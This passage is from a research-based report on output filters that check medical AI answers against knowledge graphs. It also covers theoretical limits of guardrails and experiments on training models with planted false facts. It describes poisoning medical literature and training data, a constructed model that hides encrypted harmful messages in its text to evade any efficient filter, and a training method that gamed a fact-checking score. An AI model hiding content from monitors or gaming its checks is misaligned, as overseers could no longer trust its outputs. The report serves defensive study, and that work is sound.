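Among the answers the filter passes, the share of harmful ones still falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 530 at the higher false alarm rate, or 1 in 950 at the lower one. But if the hospital blocks every flagged answer, it loses between 22.5% and 56% of the harmless ones. If it shows doctors a warning instead, they will see between 24 and 61 false warnings for each real one, and will probably learn to ignore them. For half the flags to be correct, a filter with the same recall could flag no more than about 0.9% of harmless answers.

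All this assumes that the error rates would stay the same on a real assistant's answers, which is doubtful. The test passages came from small models completing sentence fragments. A better model might write fewer odd claims that fail to match the graph, but its answers would also be longer, and each extra claim could trigger a false alarm.

The high share of harmful passages also inflates the F1 score. If 71% of the passages were harmful, a filter that flagged every passage would have scored 83%, not far below the real filter's 85.7%.

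### What the filter needs from its reference

The lookup itself is very accurate when claims use the graph's wording. Alber and colleagues took triplets straight from BIOS, scrambled some of them to make false ones, and found that the filter classified 99.4% correctly. Accuracy was 72.4% with triplets that GPT-4 had extracted from real passages and 77.8% with manually extracted ones. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from claims that are missing from the graph or worded differently there.

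The researchers' version of the BIOS graph had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets, or about 19 triplets per concept. The full graph is much larger, but they removed synonyms and relied on the embeddings to match them.

They also tried the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies. It captured only about 11% of true relationships. For example, it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The filter's recall still rose to 94.5%, because it flags every claim missing from its graph, and a graph with so few relationships leaves out most claims, true or false. By the same calculation as before, this version flagged about 92% of harmless passages.

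*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes fuller use of UMLS by accepting indirect links. Its checker, FAITH, finds the shortest path between the two concepts in a claim. It then scores the claim by the path's length, how general the concepts along it are, and how closely the relations resemble the one claimed. An answer's score is the average over its claims. These averages correlated at 0.70 with ratings by 20 clinicians, though the test used only 16 questions. When clinicians marked the worst claim in an answer, FAITH identified it with a recall of 59% and a precision of 65%. Finding the worst claim is harder than flagging a whole answer, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 91.9%.

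FAITH also handles missing knowledge differently. If the graph lacks a concept, FAITH labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score. This avoids false alarms about new drugs but leaves false claims about them unchecked. Averaging the claims' scores is also risky, because one dangerous sentence in a long, otherwise accurate answer will hardly change the result. FAITH keeps a score for each claim, so an operator could avoid this by applying the threshold to the lowest one.

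The reference can also contain errors, including deliberate ones. BIOS comes from published research, so someone who publishes a fake paper might be able to corrupt such a graph. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, using a graph they built from 3,818,528 papers. They added one machine-written abstract meant to promote a drug for a disease, then ranked all the drugs by their apparent relevance to that disease. For 71.3% of drug–disease pairs, the single abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

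A filter like the one built on BIOS only checks whether a triplet exists and doesn't rank anything, so another of Yang and colleagues' experiments is more relevant. They gave altered copies of real abstracts to four programs that extract relations from text, and the programs recorded a false link for at least 30% of the drug–disease pairs. If such a link entered a filter's graph, the filter would approve the false claim. The experiment didn't test whether an attacker could get a true link removed or overruled, which would be necessary to hide the interaction between drugs A and B.

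Rare and new drugs were the easiest to promote. Graphs built from preprints, which haven't been peer-reviewed, were more vulnerable than graphs built from reviewed papers. Yang and colleagues also built a detector for malicious links. At its strictest setting, it weakened the attack but also discarded many real links, which would cause more false alarms in a filter. A detector based on GPT-4 let 78.2% of the malicious papers through at a comparably strict setting. A drug database that pharmacists maintain by hand should be harder to poison this way, though it takes more work to keep up to date.

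### Checking against the web or with another model

No knowledge graph covers everything people ask about, so many fact-checking systems search the web instead. They split an answer into claims, search for evidence on each one and have a language model decide whether the evidence supports the claim. A simpler option is to have a second model judge the answer from its own knowledge, without a search.

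Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, compared both approaches on two sets of general claims. They measured the share of unsupported claims that each system wrongly passed:

| System | Searches per answer | Passed on VeriFastScore's test set | Passed on FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
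| EAVer | 3 | 42% | 36% |

Even the best systems passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. The true figure may be higher, since the scoring appears to leave out claims that a system failed to extract. SAFE made by far the most searches, yet on FaStFact-Bench it did worse than a model that made none.

Training helped much more. EAVer uses Qwen3-8B, a small open model that accepted about 89% of unsupported claims on both test sets before it was trained. Zheng and colleagues trained it to group related claims, search when unsure and reuse what it found. Models without such training tend to accept whatever they read, so they filter poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models, so a current model might do better as a judge.

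A verdict also depends on which source the system checks. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked the same claims from biographies against the web and against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. The paper also found that this kind of checker counted repeated and irrelevant claims as supported, and that one training method got a better score by exploiting this flaw. Developers who train a model to pass its own filter may therefore get answers that pass more often without being more accurate.

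Checking answers by searching the web has another weakness against poisoning, because the search may return the same false pages that corrupted the model. The chatbots that repeated the invented hot-dog ranking almost certainly found it through a web search.

A second model that relies on its stored knowledge may have learned the falsehood too, especially if its developers trained it on the same web crawl. Even without poisoning, model judges don't reliably agree with doctors. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study of 270 medical questions in which five open models agreed with human reviewers between 68% and 99% of the time, depending on the model and the type of problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two studies with less favourable results. In one, ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI judges. In the other, the best of five judges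 matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several judges helped only a little.

A specialised database is clearly better than a language model at finding drug interactions, or at least it was better than older models. Artsi and colleagues describe a comparison, based on real patients' medication lists, in which established drug-checking systems found 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 found 80. GPT-4 also gave different answers when researchers repeated the same question.

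Some systems combine several kinds of evidence. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes a checker that tests each claim against retrieved text and against a graph of drugs and diseases, then merges the results into one confidence score. This could help when only one of the two sources covers a claim.

### The practical case for filters

Despite these problems, filters have advantages over protecting the training data. They can catch errors from any source. The wrong answer about drugs A and B might come from a poisoned page, an honest mistake in a textbook, an outdated guideline or the model's own guesswork. The lookup is the same in each case, so the hospital doesn't need to know whether anyone attacked the model.

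A filter is also quick to correct. If regulators announce a new interaction, an operator can add it to the reference the same day, and the filter will use it for the next answer. Retraining a model takes much longer and, as Davidson and colleagues found, can leave the old belief partly in place.

Most hospitals buy their models and can't inspect the weights or the training data, but they can check the text that comes out. NYU Langone, the medical centre where Alber and colleagues work, describes their filter as independent of the model, interpretable and easy to run on consumer-grade hardware. The tested version doesn't run entirely on such hardware, because it sends every answer to GPT-4 for extraction. A hospital could use a small open model for that step instead. Zhou and colleagues found that this made extraction only slightly worse in their own checker. Because the filter is interpretable,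 a doctor can see which claim caused a flag and look that claim up.

There is also some evidence that filters improve the answers people receive. Zhou and colleagues used FAITH to score GPT-4o's answers to medical exam questions and withheld the lowest-scoring ones. The accuracy of the remaining answers rose, and by more than when they withheld the answers GPT-4o was least certain about.

An operator can also use more than one filter. If two filters each missed 81 harmful answers in 1,000 and their misses were unrelated, only about 7 would get past both. In practice they would probably miss many of the same answers, particularly if they shared a reference or an extraction model, and their false alarms would add up. (The next section covers what can be proved about the limits of filters in general.)

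A narrow filter may be better than a general one for catching the most dangerous errors. A program that recognises drug names and looks up each pair in a curated database doesn't have to interpret "safe with". But it would check only drug pairs, so the hospital would need other tools for doses, allergies and everything else a doctor might ask about.

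## What theory says about the limits of output filters

The filter that Alber and colleagues tested missed 81 harmful answers in every 1,000. A better reference or a better way of extracting claims might lower that number. Researchers have proved that, for some kinds of rule, no amount of work could bring the number of misses to zero, but most of their proofs concern situations quite unlike a false claim about two drugs.

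### Judging an answer by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats a filter as a function that passes any permissible text and replaces everything else with something harmless, such as a refusal. The filter can judge text by its wording, as in a ban on listed slurs, or by its meaning, as in a ban on instructions for illegal acts. A ban on false medical claims concerns meaning.

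A filter can easily compare text with a list of banned wording, but checking what the text means can be impossible. The clearest case is when the text is a computer program. Suppose the rule forbids programs that delete a user's files, and a model writes a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the files if the calculation ever finishes. To judge this program, a filter has to work out whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

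Computer scientists call a set of texts decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text, whether it belongs to the set. The algorithm must always finish, but there is no limit on how long it can take. If no such algorithm exists, the set is undecidable. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the set of permissible outputs is undecidable when a model can write programs and the rule for what is permissible depends on what those programs do.

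Rice's theorem doesn't technically apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory and texts of any length. Another result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a user can tell the model to put its answers into a code, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read. For any harmful answer and any harmless one, some code swaps the two, so a harmless-looking text might be the harmful one in disguise. A filter that has to block harmful answers in every possible code therefore can't safely pass any text, and the only consistent rules are to forbid everything or nothing.

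This has little bearing on poisoned knowledge, because it depends on a user who wants the harmful text and can decode it. The doctor asking about drugs A and B reads the answer as written and wants it to be right. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a more recent proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them. The same objection applies, because the doctor isn't looking for such a prompt.

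### When a perfect filter exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give an exact condition for a perfect filter. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A filter is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and perfect if it is both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a filter can block everything or pass everything.

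One theorem covers models that can produce every finite string of text. For such a model, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

One direction of the proof is short, because an algorithm that can decide whether any given text breaks the policy can serve as the filter.

For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect filter. It judges each output together with the prompt that led to it, so classifying a text requires a prompt that can produce it. Because the model can produce every string, a program can find such a prompt by trying prompts and random settings one after another until the text appears. The program then gives the prompt and the text to the filter, which classifies the text correctly. This procedure always finishes, whatever the text, so the policy is decidable.

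If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many texts, an engineer could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections, but the theorem rules out a perfect filter. Using another language model as the filter doesn't help, and neither does randomness. Any filter that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on some output.

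### Truth as the policy

Amer and colleagues apply this to a filter that blocks false statements. They use statements about whole numbers, built from addition, multiplication and logical terms such as "for every". Kurt Gödel's 1931 work implies that no machine can list all the true statements of this kind without also listing false ones. But a machine with a perfect truth filter could list only the true ones, and all of them, by going through every statement in order and printing those the filter passed. So no perfect truth filter exists for arithmetic.

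Some policies about truth are still decidable. If the statements use only addition, for example, an algorithm can determine whether each one is true.

A finite list of facts is easier still to check. For the 2,000 drugs in the earlier example, a table could record which pairs are dangerous, and a program could check any claim about a pair against it. As long as the policy defines exactly which sentences count as such claims, the policy is decidable, and neither Glukhov's nor Amer's results rule out a perfect filter for it. Alber and colleagues' filter was close to perfect when claims already used the wording of its graph.

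Every deployed model also stops at some maximum length, so its forbidden outputs form a finite set. Finite sets are always decidable, because an algorithm can contain the whole list. This helps little in practice, because someone would have to know which outputs belong on the list, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens.

A filter for drug facts is therefore limited by its coverage and by the quality of its reference table. Amer and colleagues' theorem takes the policy as given, good or bad. If the table wrongly lists drugs A and B as safe together, a filter can enforce it perfectly and still pass the dangerous answer every time.

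*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines what a reference has to contain. In its model, a detector receives an endless series of true statements and, after each one, guesses whether a language model ever produces falsehoods. The detector succeeds if its guesses eventually become correct and stay correct. The paper proves that no detector can succeed for most collections of possible "worlds", where each world makes different statements true. Roughly, this is because the detector can't tell whether a statement that hasn't appeared yet is false or is true and still to come.

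If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can always succeed. BIOS, the graph that Alber and colleagues' filter uses, contains few such examples, because almost all its relations are positive. Karbasi and colleagues assume that all the examples are labelled correctly, so their guarantee doesn't cover a detector trained on poisoned data.

### Infinitely many mistakes and a low error rate

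A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong rarely, because the mistakes may all involve texts that a model hardly ever produces. Amer and colleagues construct such a filter from a finite set of answers that covers more than 99.9% of what the model produces in ordinary use. The filter passes the permitted answers in that set and blocks everything else, so it never lets a forbidden answer through and wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. The same construction works for any policy and any error rate above zero, so the theorem sets no minimum for the average error. Someone still has to know which answers in the set are permitted, which again requires a reference.

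The 81 misses in 1,000 therefore tell us about one filter's design and reference, and have nothing to do with undecidability.

A low average can still hide a serious weakness if an attacker chooses the cases. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound for the expected loss each time someone uses the model:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the least harm such an output does. The bound holds no matter how low the filter's average error is.

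The formula describes attackers who write prompts, but someone who poisons training data has a similar advantage because they choose which falsehood the model learns. Even if the filter's average recall is high, they can pick a falsehood that its reference doesn't cover.

Checking what a system does is sometimes easier than checking what it writes. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. Suppose the hospital's assistant can enter prescriptions itself. A monitor could block any order for drug B when the patient already takes drug A. It wouldn't have to interpret the assistant's explanation, but it would still need the information that the two drugs are dangerous together.

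### When harmful outputs look like safe ones

A decidable policy is of little use if the algorithm that decides it takes too long to run. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. An algorithm whose running time doubles whenever the problem grows by one unit is not efficient.

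*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) proves that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones. Such a filter may run for longer than the model and still do hardly better than guessing.

The proof starts with an ordinary language model, which computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The researchers alter the model so that it makes these picks using bits that look random but contain an encrypted harmful message. The text then looks like an answer from the original model. Anyone who knows the original model can recover the bits from the text, but they need the key to decrypt the message.

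The key comes from a time-lock puzzle, a calculation designed to take a long time however many computers work on it. The puzzle gives a number r and a number n, where n is the product of two secret primes. To solve it, one squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to do the t steps one after another. Ball and colleagues make t so large that no efficient filter can finish. The theorem rests on the unproven assumption that no faster method exists without the primes. A large quantum computer could break this puzzle, though cryptographers have designed others that may resist quantum attacks.

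The output must also count as harmful, even though no efficient reader can decrypt the message. The researchers therefore define a "harmfulness oracle", which represents whether a text is harmful in the real world. The oracle recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and rates the text by its hidden message. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the oracle.

So both the model and the standard of harm were constructed for the proof. Ball and colleagues accept that their models behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have later led to real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

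That is a fair warning about deliberately malicious models, but training on false web pages is very unlikely to produce one. The model would need to control its own random draws, which software outside the weights normally makes, and to do secret arithmetic with enormous numbers.

Ball and colleagues also point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, a filter with a reliable interaction database can easily tell that "drug A is safe with drug B" is false. Their theorem is more relevant to answers whose consequences nobody can readily assess, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. A medical equivalent might be a claim about a new drug's effects after 20 years. Neither a filter nor a developer trying to clean the training data would have anything to check that claim against.

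### Whether safety has to come from inside the model

Ball and colleagues conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals", meaning the model's architecture and weights. Their theorem supports this if "safety" means a guarantee for every possible model and kind of harm. The theorem doesn't imply that filters must fail for a particular model whose errors could be found by checking its output against a database.

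The theorem does give a reason to look inside models, because the altered model handles its message in readable form before encrypting it. An inspector who could follow the computation would see the message. But a model with a false belief has no hidden message, and an inspector who found a link in the weights between "drug A with drug B" and "safe" would need the same drug database as the filter to recognise the mistake. Inspection might still help by finding the belief before any doctor asks about it.

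"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" argues that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. This suggests that a safe model should be able to judge its own answers, but such self-checks are unreliable when the model's knowledge is poisoned. A model that has learned that a dangerous drug combination is safe will probably rely on the same belief when it checks its answer. A drug database is far less capable than the model, but it can be used to catch the error because its information comes from a separate source.

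The theorem also doesn't show that training-time defences succeed, since it doesn't cover them. Amer and colleagues' argument applies to training data too, because a data filter that keeps every true document and removes every false one also has to judge text by its truth. If any string can turn up on the web, a perfect data filter exists only if the policy is decidable. A developer who checks documents against a finite list of drug facts avoids this problem, as does a hospital that checks answers against one, but both depend just as heavily on the list.

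Amer and colleagues prove that if a model produces only true statements of arithmetic, there are infinitely many true ones it cannot produce. This would hold even if its training were flawless.

### Whether anyone can certify the weights

A hospital might want an expert to certify that the finished model is sound, instead of using filters. Undecidability arguments apply to certification only for idealised models. For real models, the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

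*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify safe behaviour over all possible inputs. The theorem covers only behaviour. An algorithm can still decide properties of a machine's description, such as whether it has at most 100 internal states. Similarly, anyone with a model's files can count its layers or check that the files match the developer's copy, but neither check shows whether the model has learned something false.

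Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether any input can make a given transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produce a particular output. A certifier would need to answer questions like this to rule out a false claim under every possible wording. They prove that the question is undecidable for idealised transformers that read text of any length and compute with unlimited precision.

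The problem of checking a transformer completely and automatically becomes decidable if the input has a maximum length, or if the transformer stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. But with fixed-size numbers and no length limit, the worst cases take more than polynomial time, and Sälzer and colleagues call a complete check practically intractable.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examines how hard it is, in the worst case, to determine whether a simplified transformer with fixed precision accepts any input at all. The shortest accepted input can have a length that grows roughly like 2^(2^N), where N reflects the transformer's size. For N = 10, that length is a number with 309 digits. Checking whether two transformers always behave identically is equally hard, so a buyer couldn't count on this check to compare a suspect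 model with a clean one. Inputs that long would never fit into a real model, however, and a realistic length limit removes these particular cases.

Backdoors add a further difficulty. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers simpler networks without attention and asks whether some trigger produces the attacker's chosen output on every input. A certifier has to search through the possible triggers and, for each one, through the possible inputs. Wurm proves that this is decidable but belongs to a harder class than ordinary robustness checks, which ask only whether small changes to an input can alter the result. An untriggered false belief doesn't require the search for a trigger, though the certifier still has to consider every input. (A later section covers backdoors that no efficient test can find.)

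Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews many of these results and stresses that they concern the worst case, so particular systems and properties may be much easier to verify. Amer and colleagues point to an operating-system kernel that engineers have formally verified, even though no algorithm can verify every program. But those engineers could write their code with a proof in mind, whereas a language model's weights are learned in training rather than written by hand.

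Amer and colleagues prove that, when infinitely many outputs are forbidden, no algorithm can determine for every filter, from its code, whether it blocks them all.

A narrower certificate is feasible. Testers could ask the model the two million drug-pair questions described earlier and compare its answers with a database. This check always finishes, but any error in the database becomes an error in the certificate.

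## False beliefs that affect decisions without being stated

A model can act on a false belief without stating it, so an output filter that checks statements can miss the belief. Direct questions can miss it too. Asking a model about two million drug pairs would reveal whether it calls drugs A and B safe together, but not whether it would include both in a discharge plan when a doctor asks for one and nobody mentions interactions.

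The hospital's assistant might add drug B to a discharge plan, rank it first in a list of painkillers, leave a warning out of a leaflet, or calculate a dose from a wrong figure and give only the result. An instruction such as "take one tablet twice a day" is neither true nor false, so a filter may find no false sentence to flag. To catch the error, it would have to work out the right choice, ranking, warning or dose. It could check the discharge plan against a drug database, but to check a ranking of treatments it would need something close to a second assistant.

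Unpoisoned models also leave things out. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that routine task requests make models less likely to correct a false premise in the prompt. So a model that leaves a drug interaction out of a discharge plan may still have learned about it.

### A guessing game about capital cities

Tian and Rizoiu measured the difference between stating a false belief and acting on it. They took eight existing models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, and trained them further on short statements about capital cities. For selected countries, one copy of each model received 1,000 extra statements naming a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", while a matched copy received 1,000 naming the true one. The two copies otherwise had the same training, and the researchers repeated the comparison five times per model.

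The matched copies matter because further training can damage a model even when all the training data is true. In a side experiment, one model trained on true statements answered every direct question correctly but gave the same irrelevant passage in response to all 768 requests for a decision.

In the direct question test, the researchers gave each model five sentence openings per country and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the true capital or the planted one. They then used the same models in a game where answers determine a decision.

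Each board in the game has eight cities: the true capital, the planted one and six others. Under a fixed rule, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is among four named cities. Every city has its own pattern of expected answers, and the rule selects the city whose pattern best matches the model's answers. Any two patterns differ on four questions, so a single wrong answer never changes the result. The model doesn't see the board, and nothing in its training mentioned the game.

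Here is an invented board for France that follows this design. The other cities are Madrid, Vienna, Athens, Lisbon, Rome and Oslo:

| Is the capital of France one of these? | Expected if Paris | Expected if Berlin | A confused model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paris, Madrid, Vienna, Athens | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. Berlin, Madrid, Lisbon, Athens | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Paris, Berlin, Vienna, Lisbon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
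| 4. Rome, Vienna, Lisbon, Athens | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Paris, Madrid, Rome, Lisbon | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Berlin, Madrid, Rome, Vienna | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Paris, Berlin, Rome, Athens | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 have different answers depending on whether the capital is Paris or Berlin. Berlin scores higher than Paris if the model answers at least three of them as though Berlin were the capital. If it answers only two that way, the cities tie, and the rule takes into account how confident the answers were.

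The confused model's answers, in the last column, favour Paris on questions 1 and 2 and Berlin on questions 5 and 6. The model also makes an ordinary mistake on question 4. Its answers match the Paris and Berlin patterns four times each and the Vienna pattern six times, so the rule picks Vienna even though nobody planted it.

### Most false answers did not become false decisions

After false training, the models preferred the planted capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, the rule picked it on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards. Some of those picks would have happened without the false training, which raised the share by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with the matched copies.

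| Model | Planted capital preferred on direct test | Planted city picked: true training | Planted city picked: false training | Right city picked: true training | Right city picked: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
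| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Most decisions stayed correct in seven of the eight models, all but the smallest, which played badly even after true training. The rise was 4.4 points or less in six models, and in Qwen3.5-9B it was smaller than the variation between runs. Larger models often showed small effects, but one of them, Gemma-2-9B, had a rise of 10.3 points.

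These small effects came from heavy poisoning. In the runs for which Tian and Rizoiu report a poison rate, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens, far more than an attacker could expect to achieve in a web-scale dataset. With 4,000 false statements per country, the rise grew to between 4.5 and 17.2 points in the six models tested.

Much of the gap seems to come from the form of the question. When the smallest model had to name the capital from all eight cities, it still chose the planted one 94.5% of the time. When it had to use the capital to answer one question whose answer depended on which of the two cities was the capital, it favoured the planted side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% after true training.

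### Facts that passed the direct test

A correct answer on the direct test didn't guarantee correct decisions. Tian and Rizoiu examined this in the two smallest models, using 500 false statements per country so that the models would retain some true facts. In each model, the true capital still scored higher in 15 of 33 cases, where a case is one country in one training run.

Those 15 apparently sound facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model's pick changed from the true capital to the planted one, and for 12 of 18 in the other model. Comparisons between two truthfully trained copies showed an average of only 3 such changes for the smaller model and 1.5 for the other.

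Each case had 25 boards, so there were 26 changes across 375 boards, a rate of about 7%. The rate was about 8% for facts that failed the direct test. Passing the test therefore barely affected the risk of a planted decision in this model, although the risk was fairly low in both groups.

The direct test only records which capital is more probable, so it doesn't detect when false training shrinks the true capital's lead without reversing it. Among the facts that passed in the smaller model, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable per token as the planted one before the false training, and about 1.2 times as probable after it. Among those that failed, the planted capital ended up about 1.3 times as probable as the true one, so the two groups differed little despite their opposite test results.

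When one answer scores only slightly higher than another, the model may still write the lower-scoring one. In single runs of three models, some written answers named the planted capital although the true one had scored higher. The researchers found no answers that named the true capital when the planted one had scored higher.

### Errors beyond the planted answer

Training on false information also led models to give wrong answers other than the planted city. Accuracy fell by between 3.3 and 26.4 points across the eight models. Gemma-2-9B had the largest drop, and the planted city accounted for only 10.3 of its 26.4 points.

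The board above shows one way this can happen. If some answers favour Paris and others favour Berlin, together they can point to Vienna. The smallest model's answers fit this explanation. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions where the true and planted capitals required different answers, and rose slightly, from 73.1% to 76.2%, on the others.

Gemma's drop in accuracy may have a different cause. In a separate run with fewer false statements, its accuracy fell on both kinds of question, and it fell more on those where the false fact made no difference. That looks like general damage to the model's ability to answer such questions.

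Other researchers have found effects beyond the planted facts. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, trained models on mixtures of true and false statements about facts such as the atomic number of gold. When at least 90% of the statements were false, more than 55% of answers changed to the planted ones. The models also got worse at commonsense reasoning, although their results on alignment benchmarks hardly changed. Searching a model's output for the planted falsehood would miss this kind of damage.

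### A false story without its number

The capital-city experiment used artificial statements, so Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users posted that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, the police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

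The researchers trained copies of a small model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, with three runs of each. The false posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens in the first group. The researchers then asked each copy 12 questions calling for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires.

Of 36 answers from copies trained on the false posts, 15 contained the false claim that there had been arrests for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the 12 questions didn't mention arson, yet 13 of the 15 false claims appeared in answers to them. The results varied between runs, from 2 to 8 false claims in 12 answers.

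Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others mentioned 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a filter looking for the false number would have missed more than half. A better filter would check whether the people had been arrested for arson or charged over particular fires, but the reference it checks against would have to record that distinction.

The researchers varied the number and the wording in the posts separately to see which led the model to learn the false story. Passages about arson arrests led to false assertions in 58.3% of answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but correctly referred to charges led to none. The wording mattered more than the number, although each figure comes from only 12 answers.

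In another test, the researchers asked for the number of people charged and checked whether the reply was above 50 and above 100. As training went on, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results on the two thresholds rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds, so those results stayed wrong. This test is limited evidence about poisoning, because copies trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 wrong and no copy ended up answering 24.

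In a further test, putting the correct legal categories in the prompt removed the arrest claim from all 12 answers. The hospital could similarly give its assistant an up-to-date interaction list, which might prevent an error even if the model's stored knowledge was still corrupted.

### What retraining on the truth repaired

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair poisoned models by training them on true statements. In the first experiment, false statements had replaced every true one about the selected countries' capitals in the poisoned data. After the repair, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game they led to the right city on 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Truthfully trained copies that received the same extra training scored 88.4%.

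The researchers conclude that correction restores the factual answer but not the decisions built on it. Other figures in the paper suggest that the poor decisions after the repair had a cause other than the false belief. Before the repair, the poisoned models scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game, so the false capitals had done little harm there. After the repair, the rule picked the planted city on only 25 of 825 boards, and the models answered "true" to about half of the questions whether or not that was correct.

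Apparently, the repair itself had destroyed the ability to answer this kind of question, but only in poisoned models. Equally long training that left out the selected countries did less damage. A developer who relied on the direct test would release the repaired model without noticing the problem.

This result comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one kind of fact. The researchers had planned to test nine combinations of model and fact type, but in six of them the original models couldn't play the game well enough. In two more, some truthfully trained copies became too weak at the game for a fair comparison.

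Correction worked better when the poisoned data kept the true statements alongside the false ones, which is closer to what happens on the web. Both poisoned and clean models then preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons, and the poisoned models still chose correctly on 82.7% of boards, down from 88.8%. The poison still had some effect, as shown by the true capital's much smaller lead than in the clean models.

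Merely stopping the false statements didn't help. After further training that left out the selected countries, the number of answers that began with a planted city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

### From direct questions to filters

Tian and Rizoiu tested ways of questioning a model, not output filters, so applying their results to filters is an inference. In their game, each wrong yes-or-no answer is a false statement that a filter with a list of capitals could catch. The game resembles the hospital's problem only if those intermediate answers stay inside the model and the doctor sees just the final choice.

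In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 generated documents for each false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then asked the model for code to control a smart oven, safety advice for a bakery and an estimate of its maintenance budget. Models generally used the planted facts in such tasks, except when the facts were blatantly false, so a model could write code that sets an oven to the wrong temperature without stating anything about cakes.

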